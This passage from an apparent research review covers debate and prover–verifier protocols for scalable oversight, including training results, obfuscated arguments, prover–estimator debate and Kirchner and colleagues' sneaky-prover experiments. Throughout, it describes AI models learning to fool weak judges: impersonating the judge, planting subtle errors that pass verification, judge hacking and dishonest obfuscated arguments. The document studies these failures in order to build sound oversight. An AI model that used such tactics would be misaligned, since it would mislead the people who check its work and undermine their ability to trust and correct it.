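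The correct value is 5. The first step reaches one neighbour, and after that every two steps have an even chance of reaching the other, which takes four more steps on average. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but it reached that conclusion through an arithmetic mistake. The judge had to answer with a single word, so it could not work through the calculation. Selection had found the critique that this judge was most likely to accept, and in this case its conclusion happened to be correct.

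Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training the critic together with the proposer is essential. In their preliminary runs, debates with a frozen critic did the same as or worse than judge-only training, but they give no figures.

The results may disagree for several reasons. Kenton and colleagues found a benefit of about two points at its peak, and an effect of that size could easily have gone unnoticed with 28 questions. Arcadia Alignment's unselected critic was also stronger than it sounds, because each solution's score was an average over all of its critiques, which is much less noisy than the score from a frozen critic that writes one critique per solution. In a follow-up analysis, the group found that this averaging helped a great deal, while picking the harshest critique added little, except on programming problems when the proposer could reply.

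The most likely reason is the amount of optimisation. For the proposer, a frozen critic and a frozen judge together act as one fixed grader, though a better one than the judge alone. Thousands of training updates may find weak points in that grader that picking the best of 20 solutions would miss. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually exploit its flaws. Arcadia Alignment similarly suggests that training the critic may help only once the proposer has begun to fool an untrained one. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it cannot reproduce a habit like impersonating the judge, which spread to nearly every problem during training.

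An experiment could separate these explanations by training proposers with the same amount of computation against a frozen critic, a frozen critic whose scores are averaged over many critiques, and a critic that learns. Training would have to continue well past the point where judge-only accuracy starts to fall. The case that a critic helps is fairly strong, but so far only preliminary runs suggest that the critic has to learn.

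### Did training reach an equilibrium?

The debate theorems apply to players close to an equilibrium. A steady reward is poor evidence that the players are close to one, because two players who keep learning new tricks at the same speed will also split the votes in a steady proportion.

Kenton and colleagues therefore matched proposers against critics from slightly different stages of training. If a later proposer beats the same critic more often than an earlier one did, the proposer is still improving. By this test, the critic improved until about 25% of the way through training and the proposer until about 40%, when validation accuracy also levelled off. After that, the win rates were fairly stable, and the researchers saw no clear sign of the models cycling through the same strategies.

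This is the best evidence so far that debate training can stabilise, but it compares each player only with versions from nearby points in the same run. Buhl and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which one player is frozen while the other keeps training. A critic that has stopped improving in ordinary training might still find a winning strategy by practising against a frozen proposer.

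The other experiments are less reassuring. In the experiment with the Llama judge, the critic was still changing the judge's behaviour while the proposer improved, so the players had clearly not settled into stable strategies. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, trained models on the more elaborate prover–estimator protocol and found that the theory's incentives did not reliably carry over to training.

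Training can stabilise while the proposer is still less accurate than it could be. Kenton and colleagues' proposer levelled off at 74.7% accuracy, although training on verified answers had brought the same model to 77.3%. If the additional correct solutions would have won their debates, the proposer had a better strategy available and training stopped before finding it. If they would have lost, the game has an equilibrium that does not reward some correct answers, and more training would not help. One way to tell these cases apart is to enter the solutions from the verified-answer run in debates against the trained critic and count the judge's votes.

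## Breaking a hard argument into parts a judge can check

The judge in Kenton and colleagues' training runs had to rule on a whole solution at once. The debate theorems get most of their power from recursion, which those runs left out. As in the example of counting primes, the debaters keep splitting the disputed claim until the judge can settle what is left, and whoever wins that last dispute wins the debate.

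Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an AI system that writes a large software change. A second system reviews it and claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The first system traces the function through that input. The reviewer objects to a library call in the trace because the live system runs a different version of the library from the one in the documentation, so the judge only has to look up a version number.

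If each claim splits into ten subclaims and the splitting goes six levels deep, the full argument has a million endpoints, and the debate follows a single path to one of them. Some shortcut like this is necessary because, as the 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long to write out once every step has to make sense to a person. But following one path exposes a false claim only if the critic picks a false subclaim at every level.

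### An error that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems, with human judges. Each judge had full marks on a short test of critical reasoning and at least one wrong answer on an easy physics quiz. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of their terms partway through, and the researchers found rules to counter both tactics. One rule let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement, and so could not adjust its meaning to suit what came later. The researchers found no rule to counter what they called obfuscated arguments.

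Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. The honest debater runs a quick mathematical test that shows the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims it is prime, picks some number X, and argues that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which, round after round, could factor the number. If he has to guess, and only one of the two claims is false each time, his chance of having picked the false claim in all of the first 20 rounds is about one in a million.

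The judge can't side with a critic just because the critic is sure there is an error somewhere, since a dishonest critic could say the same about the honest debater's proof that the test works. In both debates the judge sees a long argument in which almost every step checks out. With RSA-2048, the honest debater might persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the proof should be much easier than finding a factor, so Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to make a real debate fail. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they could not tell the two kinds of argument apart.

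A dishonest debater can build an argument for a false claim without knowing where the error is. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false. The debater asserts "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, and if A is false, the first one is. The debater can split each assertion again in the same way, using new uncertain statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

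Honest arguments can be unwieldy too. Barnes and Christiano wrote two honest arguments about physics problems, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement at any endpoint was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. These examples show that the problem can arise in ordinary language, but not how often. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

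They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough to search, or so robust that it takes many errors to overturn them. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires, among other things, a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments.

### Betting against the estimator

In most recursive debates, the critic has to point to the false subclaim. In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, the critic only has to express reasonable doubt. Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into parts, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. Alice then has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

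1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice receives a small payment if a random draw from Bob's probability matches her answer.
2. Alice bets that Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. She splits the claim into subclaims that settle it by an agreed rule, such as "true if all of them are true" or "true if most of them are".
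4. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. They can depend on one another, so he can say that exactly one is false without saying which.
5. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false, and the rule turns the labels into an answer to the current claim. Alice wins or loses her bet according to how far this answer differs from Bob's earlier estimate. This punishes Bob if his estimates for the parts don't fit his estimate for the whole.
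6. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and the players repeat steps 2 to 5 on it. At the bottom, the judge's own answer replaces the random draw.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes grow at every level, so the bet that the judge settles counts most.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number is prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both players know from a quick primality test that one range does, but neither knows which. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0%. He gives each subclaim 90% and adds that exactly one is false, so his estimates are consistent. If Alice picks a range and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob hasn't found the factor.

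Suppose that Alice has a sound argument with ten necessary steps, and Bob lies by claiming that one of them is wrong. He again gives each step a 90% probability of being correct. This time Alice gains 0.1 whichever step she picks. On average, the protocol distinguishes the honest argument from the obfuscated one, but by a small margin that shrinks with every further level of splitting.

### A stable and an unstable argument

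Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this weakness with a number ρ. If each of Bob's probabilities for the subclaims is off by at most ε, his probability for the parent claim can be off by at most ρε. An argument is stable if ρ is small.

Suppose nine studies support a conclusion. Under one rule, the conclusion holds if most of the studies are sound, and under the other it holds only if all nine are. All nine are sound, but Bob wants to give the conclusion a probability of 0%.

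If the conclusion requires most of the nine studies to be sound, Bob must say that at least five are not. His probabilities then average at most 44%, so at least one is off by 56 percentage points or more. If the conclusion requires all nine to be sound, he can say that exactly one is flawed and give each study an 89% chance of being sound, which is off by only 11 points. The conclusion can be off by at most 100 points, so ρ is 1.8 under the first rule and 9 under the second.

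The stakes have to match ρ. With d levels of splitting, Alice earns 1/ρ^(d+1) for agreeing with Bob's first estimate, and the stakes rise by a factor of ρ at each level until the judge settles a bet at full value. With one level and stakes set for ρ = 1.8, Alice earns 0.31 if both players are honest. If Bob lies about the first argument, she earns at least 0.56, so he does worse by lying. If he lies about the second, she earns only 0.11, so he does better by lying and she gets less than she should for a correct answer.

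Higher stakes remove Bob's reason to lie about the second argument, but the payment for being right becomes tiny.

| Rule | ρ | Alice's payment, one level | Alice's payment, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the nine must be sound | 1.8 | 0.31 | 0.095 |
| All nine must be sound | 9 | 0.012 | 0.00015 |

This protocol is complete if an honest Alice earns at least this payment on average, whatever Bob does. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her argument, and the argument must be stable enough for the chosen ρ.

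Soundness does not require stability. For any fixed strategy of Alice's, some estimator limits her average reward to her accuracy times the payment an always honest Alice could count on, plus a small margin. If she is right on 70% of questions, she therefore earns at most about 70% of that payment. The estimator needs more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims per level. That term is constant if q is fixed, which is enough for the theorem, but it is about 134 million for nine subclaims.

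These results come from the July 2026 revision of the paper, which corrected an error in the original main theorem. The 2025 version also defined stability more strictly, requiring errors to shrink from the subclaims to the main claim. Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary post, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), gives an example in which Bob believes the subclaims with 90% confidence and should then believe the main claim with 95% confidence.

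Barnes responded in the comments that the protocol didn't solve her original examples. She pointed out that it had always been possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. Irving agreed that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive methods. The protocol improves soundness because Bob no longer has to solve Alice's hardest subproblem, but it does badly on long proofs in which every step matters.

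Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters write mathematical subclaims as machine-checked proofs and use prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. They show that enough independent evidence can make an argument stable, by a kind of majority vote, but the protocol does not check that the evidence is independent. If nine studies all relied on the same faulty dataset, an argument based on them would look stable even though all nine could be wrong.

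Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. Irving wrote in the same discussion that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against, so the guarantee depends on evenly matched players.

### The price of a sensitive argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her argument is, which doesn't require knowing whether any subclaim is true. If this sensitivity, ρ, is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

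Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion that requires a majority. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 support it, so she has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of picking a misdescribed paper. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false one would be enough to overturn the conclusion, and his chance could be as low as 2%. The protocol lets Bob reject an argument that a single error could overturn.

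With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate 300 times raises that chance to about 99%, whereas the complete argument would have 99³ endpoints, nearly a million. In this protocol, honest play is the best strategy for both players on every question. In prover–estimator debate, the guarantee holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

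Those calculations treat the judge's answers as the truth. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the subclaims at the bottom, an honest Alice would get through all 300 debates only about 5% of the time. Forgiving a few losses would help her, but then it would take more debates to distinguish her from a liar who also loses only occasionally. A protocol that relies on many checks therefore needs a very reliable judge, even when each check is simple.

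Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do much better. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to the judge, even with access to the entire argument and an honest Bob. The proof assumes that the endpoints are all different questions and that the only way to learn the judge's opinions is to ask.

A real critic may know more than that. In the example with the two tests, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about prime numbers is sound, but can't judge as easily which range contains a factor. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could distinguish these situations, and so accept long, fragile arguments when the debaters would have noticed an error. Li and colleagues leave open whether Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice could help get around their limit. Their own protocol doesn't use that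 ability, since Bob only calculates and samples.

### A first attempt at training

The soundness proof for prover–estimator debate shows that a good estimator exists, but it doesn't show that training will find one. The proof builds the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could run this procedure in practice.

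Guan and Hou tried to train two players, a prover and an estimator, on questions about QuALITY stories. Both started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. The prover split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, the estimator gave each subclaim a probability, and the prover chose which one to split next. Much stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the last subclaim by majority vote over several checks.

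The researchers trained the estimator to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. They updated the estimator in every iteration, for up to 100 iterations. They updated the prover every fifth iteration, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured drift from the original model barely changed. Runs with 3B and 8B models went no better, although the 8B run took four days. In a sample debate from the trained 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator assigned each subclaim a probability near 50%, even though it had access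 to the story.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and gradient-based training, but their results don't establish that. In a 100-iteration run, the prover was updated only every five iterations, about 20 times in total, and ended up behaving much as it had at the start. Because it hardly learned, the experiment can't show how the incentives would affect its behavior. Guan and Hou also list small models and shallow arguments among their limitations, and they never tested arguments with deliberately hidden errors.

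They also describe two comparison systems, a model that answers directly and an ordinary recursive debate, but report no results for either. If the ordinary debate had learned with the same models and computing budget, that would have been evidence against prover–estimator debate in particular. If it had also failed, the models or the training would have been the more likely cause.

Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on the strong models' verdicts instead of on the bets in the game, which should have made its job easier, but it still did not learn to give reliable probabilities for statements in ordinary language. The prover often struggled to produce subclaims that bore on the question, whereas the completeness guarantee assumes a prover that can break a claim up correctly and stably. The protocol therefore depends on two skills that these models lacked, and it has not been tested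 with models that have them.

In further work, Guan and Hou plan first to make the verdicts on the last subclaims consistent, because those verdicts were too noisy to be a good training signal. They would then filter the subclaims for relevance and train the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable. They would train the players together only after that, and run the tests with hidden errors last.

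### How much the judge has to read

Recursion is also supposed to save the judge's time. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a problem's debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge can read, from the transcript and the original input together, and still be sure of deciding correctly. Bits the debaters write but the judge never reads don't count.

Their main result relies on cross-examination, as in the simplest protocol of doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out a whole computation, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. If the computation has s elementary steps, each combining two earlier bits, the judge reads log₂ s bits to identify the disputed step and three more for its two inputs and Alice's result. For a million steps, the total is about 23 bits.

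If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge in a debate has to read at least about 20 bits, and choosing those bits at random barely reduces the number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe 20 as roughly enough however complex the problem is, but their upper bound depends on the size of the computation the judge would otherwise have to carry out. For a computation of a trillion steps, the bound is still only about 43 bits.

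This reduces only the judge's work. Alice may still have to write an enormous transcript. The theorem also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error and obfuscated arguments cannot arise. The paper leaves open whether real debaters can keep the judge's reading so short.

Experimenters have mostly given judges everything to read. Khan and colleagues' judges read up to 900 words of argument over three rounds, and Kenton and colleagues' judge read the full solution as well as the critique. Word counts are not comparable with the theorem's bits, since even one step of an argument in English takes many bits to write down. The important difference is that doubling the length of a computation adds one bit to the judge's reading under cross-examination, while doubling the length of a solution doubles what Kenton and colleagues' judge has to read.

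Reading everything also exposes the judge to every rhetorical trick in the transcript. A judge who saw only one disputed step would not see a proposer's approving comments on the rest of its solution. But seeing only one step can also mislead the judge. Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could make a series of true statements that together gave a false impression, so that no single statement was worth disputing. They addressed this by letting the debaters also dispute whether the statements together support the answer.

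An experimenter could measure how much less judges need to read by having debaters narrow their disagreement to one step, then showing some judges the whole transcript and others only that step with its immediate context. If the second group stayed accurate as the arguments grew longer, that would support the theory's account of why debate scales.

### Why a rebuttal is not recursion

Extra rounds have seldom helped judges. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, people were no more accurate with a second turn of counter-arguments than with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues' model judge did best after one or two rounds. A second speech made no difference in Arnesen and colleagues' experiments, and the number of rounds made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments. Elasky and colleagues' judges almost always gave the same verdict without the speeches that followed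 the first critique.

There are two partial exceptions. In their 2026 runs, Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the proposer helped when they weakened the judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a reply helped on programming problems and puzzles, but not on formal proofs. In both cases the judge could do little or no reasoning of its own, so it had more to gain from the debaters' reasoning.

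None of this tests recursion, which replaces the judge's question with a smaller one and commits both sides to the result. A rebuttal leaves the judge with the same question and more text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, the judge still had to choose between the same two statements after three rounds.

In the debate about Teena's hike, B partly conceded that the isotope lesson took place at dinner but moved on to another argument, and the judge had to weigh both cases as a whole. In a recursive debate, the two sides would first have agreed that the answer depended on where the lesson took place. The next round would have covered only that question, and the last perhaps only whether a particular line comes from the dinner scene. The judge would have read one page of the story, and B could not have won by changing the subject after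 losing on that page.

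## Training solutions that a small verifier can check

Recursive debate is a way to find the weak step in an argument that has already been written. Prover–verifier games are meant to produce solutions that are easy to check from the start. The verifier learns to check them by training against a prover that tries to fool it.

### Why the verifier has to move first

In Anil and colleagues' original game, the verifier answers a yes-or-no question after reading a message from a prover that always argues for "yes". The verifier's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log q, where q is the probability the verifier gives to "yes". The two losses are therefore identical when the correct answer is "yes", but lowering one raises the other when it is "no".

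The outcome depends on which player moves first, where moving means committing to a strategy, such as the weights of a neural network, rather than sending a message. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the strategy that is best for it given that the follower will then make its own best reply.

Anil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a game. A number x is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier sees only the prover's message and must say whether x is 1. The prover can either report x truthfully or send the same meaningless message in both cases. If the prover moves first and reports truthfully, the verifier learns to rely on the reports and gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever x is 0, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover moves first and sends the meaningless message, the verifier can only guess and the prover's average loss is one bit,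 so the prover does best by telling the verifier nothing.

If the verifier leads, it can commit to answering "yes" only when the prover reports that x is 1. The prover cannot send that report when x is 0. When x is 1, a truthful report gets the "yes" that the prover is rewarded for, so it no longer gains anything by hiding the truth.

If the prover and verifier move at the same time, honest proof and careful checking form an equilibrium. There is also a useless equilibrium in which the prover sends nonsense and the verifier ignores all messages, since neither has a reason to change unless the other does. A verifier that sees the question before choosing its strategy can simply adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that question, and never learn to check anything.

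Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings. Only two guarantee that every equilibrium is complete and sound. In both, the verifier chooses its strategy first and the question comes later.

Finding a leader's best strategy takes a lot of computation, so their experiments approximated the simultaneous game instead. They then tested whether the verifier had learned to check. High accuracy during training was not enough to show this, because the verifier might only have noticed some habit of the prover's that gave away the answer. They therefore froze the verifier and attacked it by training the prover further and by directly optimising the messages to get a "yes".

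On two toy tasks, including the search for a blue plus sign, the frozen verifier still accepted every true claim, and at least 99% of the claims it accepted were true. A verifier trained with a purely cooperative prover accepted every false claim. For the plus-sign task, the figures come from the best of four training runs, so they show that training can produce a robust verifier but not how often it does.

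### Written solutions and the theorem

Kirchner and colleagues moved the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions of mathematics problems. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the correct final answer to problem x and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier gives the solution a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. A prover π is checkable by this verifier if two conditions hold:

- Completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
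- Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same family of models and every problem x, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness covers only provers from the same family because the aim is to decide whether to trust a model of a certain size and design, not to guard against every possible adversary.

This version of completeness also requires the prover to solve every problem. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that a model may fail on some problems and still write easily checked solutions to the others. Their version requires only that the verifier accept the prover's correct solutions. In their method, one model solves the problem and another, the translator, rewrites the solution in checkable form without changing the answer.

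In the game of Kirchner and colleagues, h is the helpful prover and s is the sneaky one. The verifier's utility is

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))],

where E is the average over problems and the loss ℓ is zero only if the score equals the solution's true correctness. The provers' joint utility is

R_P = ½ E[r(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[r(v(x, s(x)), 1 − c(x, s(x)))].

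The second argument of the reward r is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role, which for the sneaky prover means the solution is wrong. The reward must always be higher for a solution that fits the role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the score.

The theorem is that a verifier and a helpful prover are complete and sound if and only if they and some sneaky prover form a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader.

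One direction is straightforward. If the pair is complete and sound, the helpful prover already gets the highest possible reward. The sneaky prover can't get a positive score for any wrong solution, and would be rewarded even less for a correct one. The verifier's loss is already zero. No player therefore has a reason to change.

For the other direction, suppose the players are at an equilibrium. The verifier moves first and could guarantee itself zero loss by scoring every solution correctly, so its loss at equilibrium must be zero. If it gave some wrong solution a positive score, the sneaky prover, moving second, would submit that solution, and the verifier's loss would be positive. Its loss would also be positive if it marked down the helpful prover's correct solutions. A helpful prover with a wrong answer would gain by switching to a correct one.

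This argument assumes that the verifier has a strategy that scores everything correctly. Anil and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption, that some available verifier is complete and sound. A small neural network may have no such strategy. The theorem therefore shows that the incentives favor the intended behavior, but leaves open whether a verifier much weaker than the prover can score everything correctly.

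### The training loop

Kirchner and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems, to which they added 100,000 synthetic ones. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half.

Each round begins with training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. In round 0, all the solutions come from the original prover. In later rounds, some of them are replaced with solutions by provers from earlier rounds, while the total stays the same and the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions stay equal.

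The researchers then freeze the verifier and train the prover with reinforcement learning, giving it a random role for each problem. In the sneaky role, they tell the prover it is in "dishonest mode" and ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid. They also warn it not to make the flaw too obvious.

Both models return to their original weights at the start of the next round, and only the collection of solutions carries over. If a later verifier is harder to fool, the reason must therefore be the solutions it learned from, not longer training.

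Freezing the verifier while the prover adapts to it imitates the order of moves in the theorem. But a true leader would anticipate the prover's best reply, while this verifier learns only from tricks that provers found in earlier rounds.

### Three ways to reward the prover

The reward that worked best, signed relative convincingness, compares each solution with others the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. Let V be the verifier's score, which in practice can be any number, and let V′ be V minus the group's average score. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the prover's role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 whether or not the solution fits the role.

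A second reward, correctness-gated convincingness, is V if the solution fits the role and −2 if it doesn't. A third reward is V regardless of correctness and has no roles, so it resembles ordinary training against a reward model.

Suppose the prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.5, so the values of V′ are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

| Solution | Score | Signed, helpful | Signed, sneaky | Gated, helpful | Gated, sneaky | Score only |
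|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 2 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| B, wrong | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| C, correct | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| D, wrong | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The signed reward breaks one of the theorem's conditions because it can penalize a helpful prover more for a correct solution than for a wrong one. The prover loses 1 for C, which is correct but unconvincing, and only 0.5 for B, which is wrong but fairly convincing. The gated reward meets both conditions, but training with it went worse.

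The rewards in the sneaky columns may explain this. Under the gated reward, D is a wrong solution that doesn't convince the verifier, but it still earns more than a correct one, so the sneaky prover can increase its reward just by being wrong and learn to be convincing later. Under the signed reward, D earns no more than C, and only a wrong solution with an above-average score earns a positive reward. In the training runs, the gated reward made the sneaky prover's accuracy fall quickly while its convincingness rose more slowly.

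Kirchner and colleagues think the two roles then developed different writing styles. If solutions in one style are mostly right and those in the other mostly wrong, a verifier can score them by style without checking any mathematics. To test whether the styles differed, they trained a very small model to guess which role had produced a solution. Under the signed reward, it could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance throughout the last. Under the gated reward, it could tell them apart easily in every round.

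This fits their explanation, though they didn't tune the gated reward carefully and suggest it might have needed more rounds. The number of training steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier fell between rounds 1 and 3 and didn't start to rise until round 5.

With the score-only reward, the researchers trained the prover each round until fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, then used its solutions to train the next verifier. Later verifiers generally resisted the same kind of prover training for longer. They became more robust to provers trained with the other two rewards only in some cases. A verifier can evidently learn to resist one kind of attack without learning to recognise errors in general.

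### How hard the verifiers were to fool

The main runs with the signed reward used a verifier about 1,000 times smaller than the prover in pretraining compute. With each round, the sneaky prover needed more steps before at least 90% of its solutions were wrong and they scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones.

The sneaky prover's mistakes also became subtler. In one late example, two flatmates want to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25, rounded this up to four gallons, and concluded that each flatmate should pay $100. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each owes $75. Everything else follows correctly from the false division. When GPT-4 graded short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds, but the lowest grade in each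 solution stayed very low, which indicates that a larger model could still find the flaw.

The number of steps might instead have grown because the helpful and sneaky provers shared weights, so that training one held back the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate attackers with each of the three rewards. Some had only the sneaky role, and others only maximised the verifier's score.

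They counted an attack with the signed or gated reward as successful if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and those solutions scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A score-only attack succeeded if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%. Maximising a sound verifier's score should lead to correct answers, so such a fall is a clear sign of judge hacking.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
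|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training and degenerate solutions |
| 1/1,000 | Signed and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0 |
| Equal | No gain in robustness over successive rounds |

The results for the largest and smallest verifiers come from the main training runs, and those for the two sizes in between come from the separate attacks. In the main runs, training progressed similarly for verifiers about 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover.

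A selection test gave similar evidence. The researchers sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from the helpful prover, assembled groups that were half right and half wrong, and had the verifier pick the one it rated highest in each group. The share of correct picks rose in later rounds. Because the groups were balanced, the prover getting more answers right can't explain this rise.

These tests show that the verifier became harder to fool, which is useful against an attacker with limited resources. They don't measure how often it accepted wrong solutions. The tests might count an attacker as failing even if its wrong solutions fooled the verifier on a fifth of the problems, because its average score would still be too low. That many errors would be a serious problem for a developer using the verifier to filter out wrong solutions.

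### Verifiers that were too small or too large

With the smallest verifier, the prover wrote solutions that were mostly filler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The task was to find the father's age, which is 45. The prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce useful concepts and notation, switched from years to dollars, and concluded that the father had paid 385 dollars.

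A weak verifier may be unable to follow a solution. *Trust but Verify* (2026) similarly warns that language models serving as verifiers without training for the role may reject good arguments or miss flaws when a question is close to the limit of their competence.

When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover reached high accuracy, but its solutions were hard to read. This failure is more surprising, since a better judge should be harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. Zhou's experiment fits this idea, since the model that trained on its own verdicts also became very good at getting wrong answers accepted.

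But poor settings could explain both failures. The researchers tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for the verifier 1,000 times smaller than the prover, then used the same mix for verifiers of every size. Larger verifiers generally led to higher peak accuracy for the prover under the score-only reward. A best verifier size may exist, but one set of runs on easy mathematics is not enough to find it.

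Kim and Lee repeated the basic pattern with open models much closer in size, a 7-billion-parameter translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. The sneaky translator, which received the correct answer so that it could avoid it, needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. They report only two rounds, so it is unclear whether the verifier would have kept improving. Their translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy, whereas a prover trained in the older way lost much of it.

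### Where the experiments depart from the theorem

The theorem describes perfect play by unrestricted provers. The experiments differ from it in at least five ways.

- The theorem lets the prover use any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions. A language model can represent only some of these rules, and its outputs are partly random. A sneaky prover might therefore miss a wrong solution that the verifier would accept.
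- Neural networks trained in turn may settle at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player but a larger one would. The theorem covers only players who have considered every alternative.
- The signed reward violates the theorem's requirement that fitting the role always pays more. The researchers chose it because it trained better.
- Training needs the correct answer to every problem. The theorem needs it too, since correctness appears in both utilities, but a developer supervising a more capable model would often not have it. Kirchner and colleagues hope that checkable writing will carry over from problems with known answers to problems without them. They trained on one dataset and did not test this.
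- Soundness covers every prover in the model family, and the researchers tried three kinds of attack. They did not try attacks that use the verifier's internal workings, or the many known methods for manipulating language models with unusual text.

The verifier's dependence on an answer key is the limitation that matters most for the protocol's purpose. This verifier learns from the key in every round, whereas debate can in principle train on the judge's verdicts alone. More attacks and better optimisation would strengthen the evidence on soundness, but they would not supply labels for questions that nobody can answer.

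### What a verifier gains by asking questions

In all of these games the prover sends a single message. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) argues that this severely limits the protocol, and that Kirchner and colleagues inherited the limit from the original game. The equivalence that Anil and colleagues proved holds only if the verifier never accepts a false claim. Interactive proofs with no such errors can handle only questions in NP, where every "yes" has a short written proof. Much of the extra power of interactive proofs comes from letting the verifier ask unpredictable questions and tolerate a small chance of error.

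Hammond and Adam-Day prove that simply allowing errors in the original game doesn't solve the problem, because its equilibria then no longer match its valid proof systems. They call a proof system valid if its worst error rates on "yes" questions and on "no" questions add up to less than 1. The original game instead minimises an average loss, so the verifier can accept more errors on rare questions to do better on common ones.

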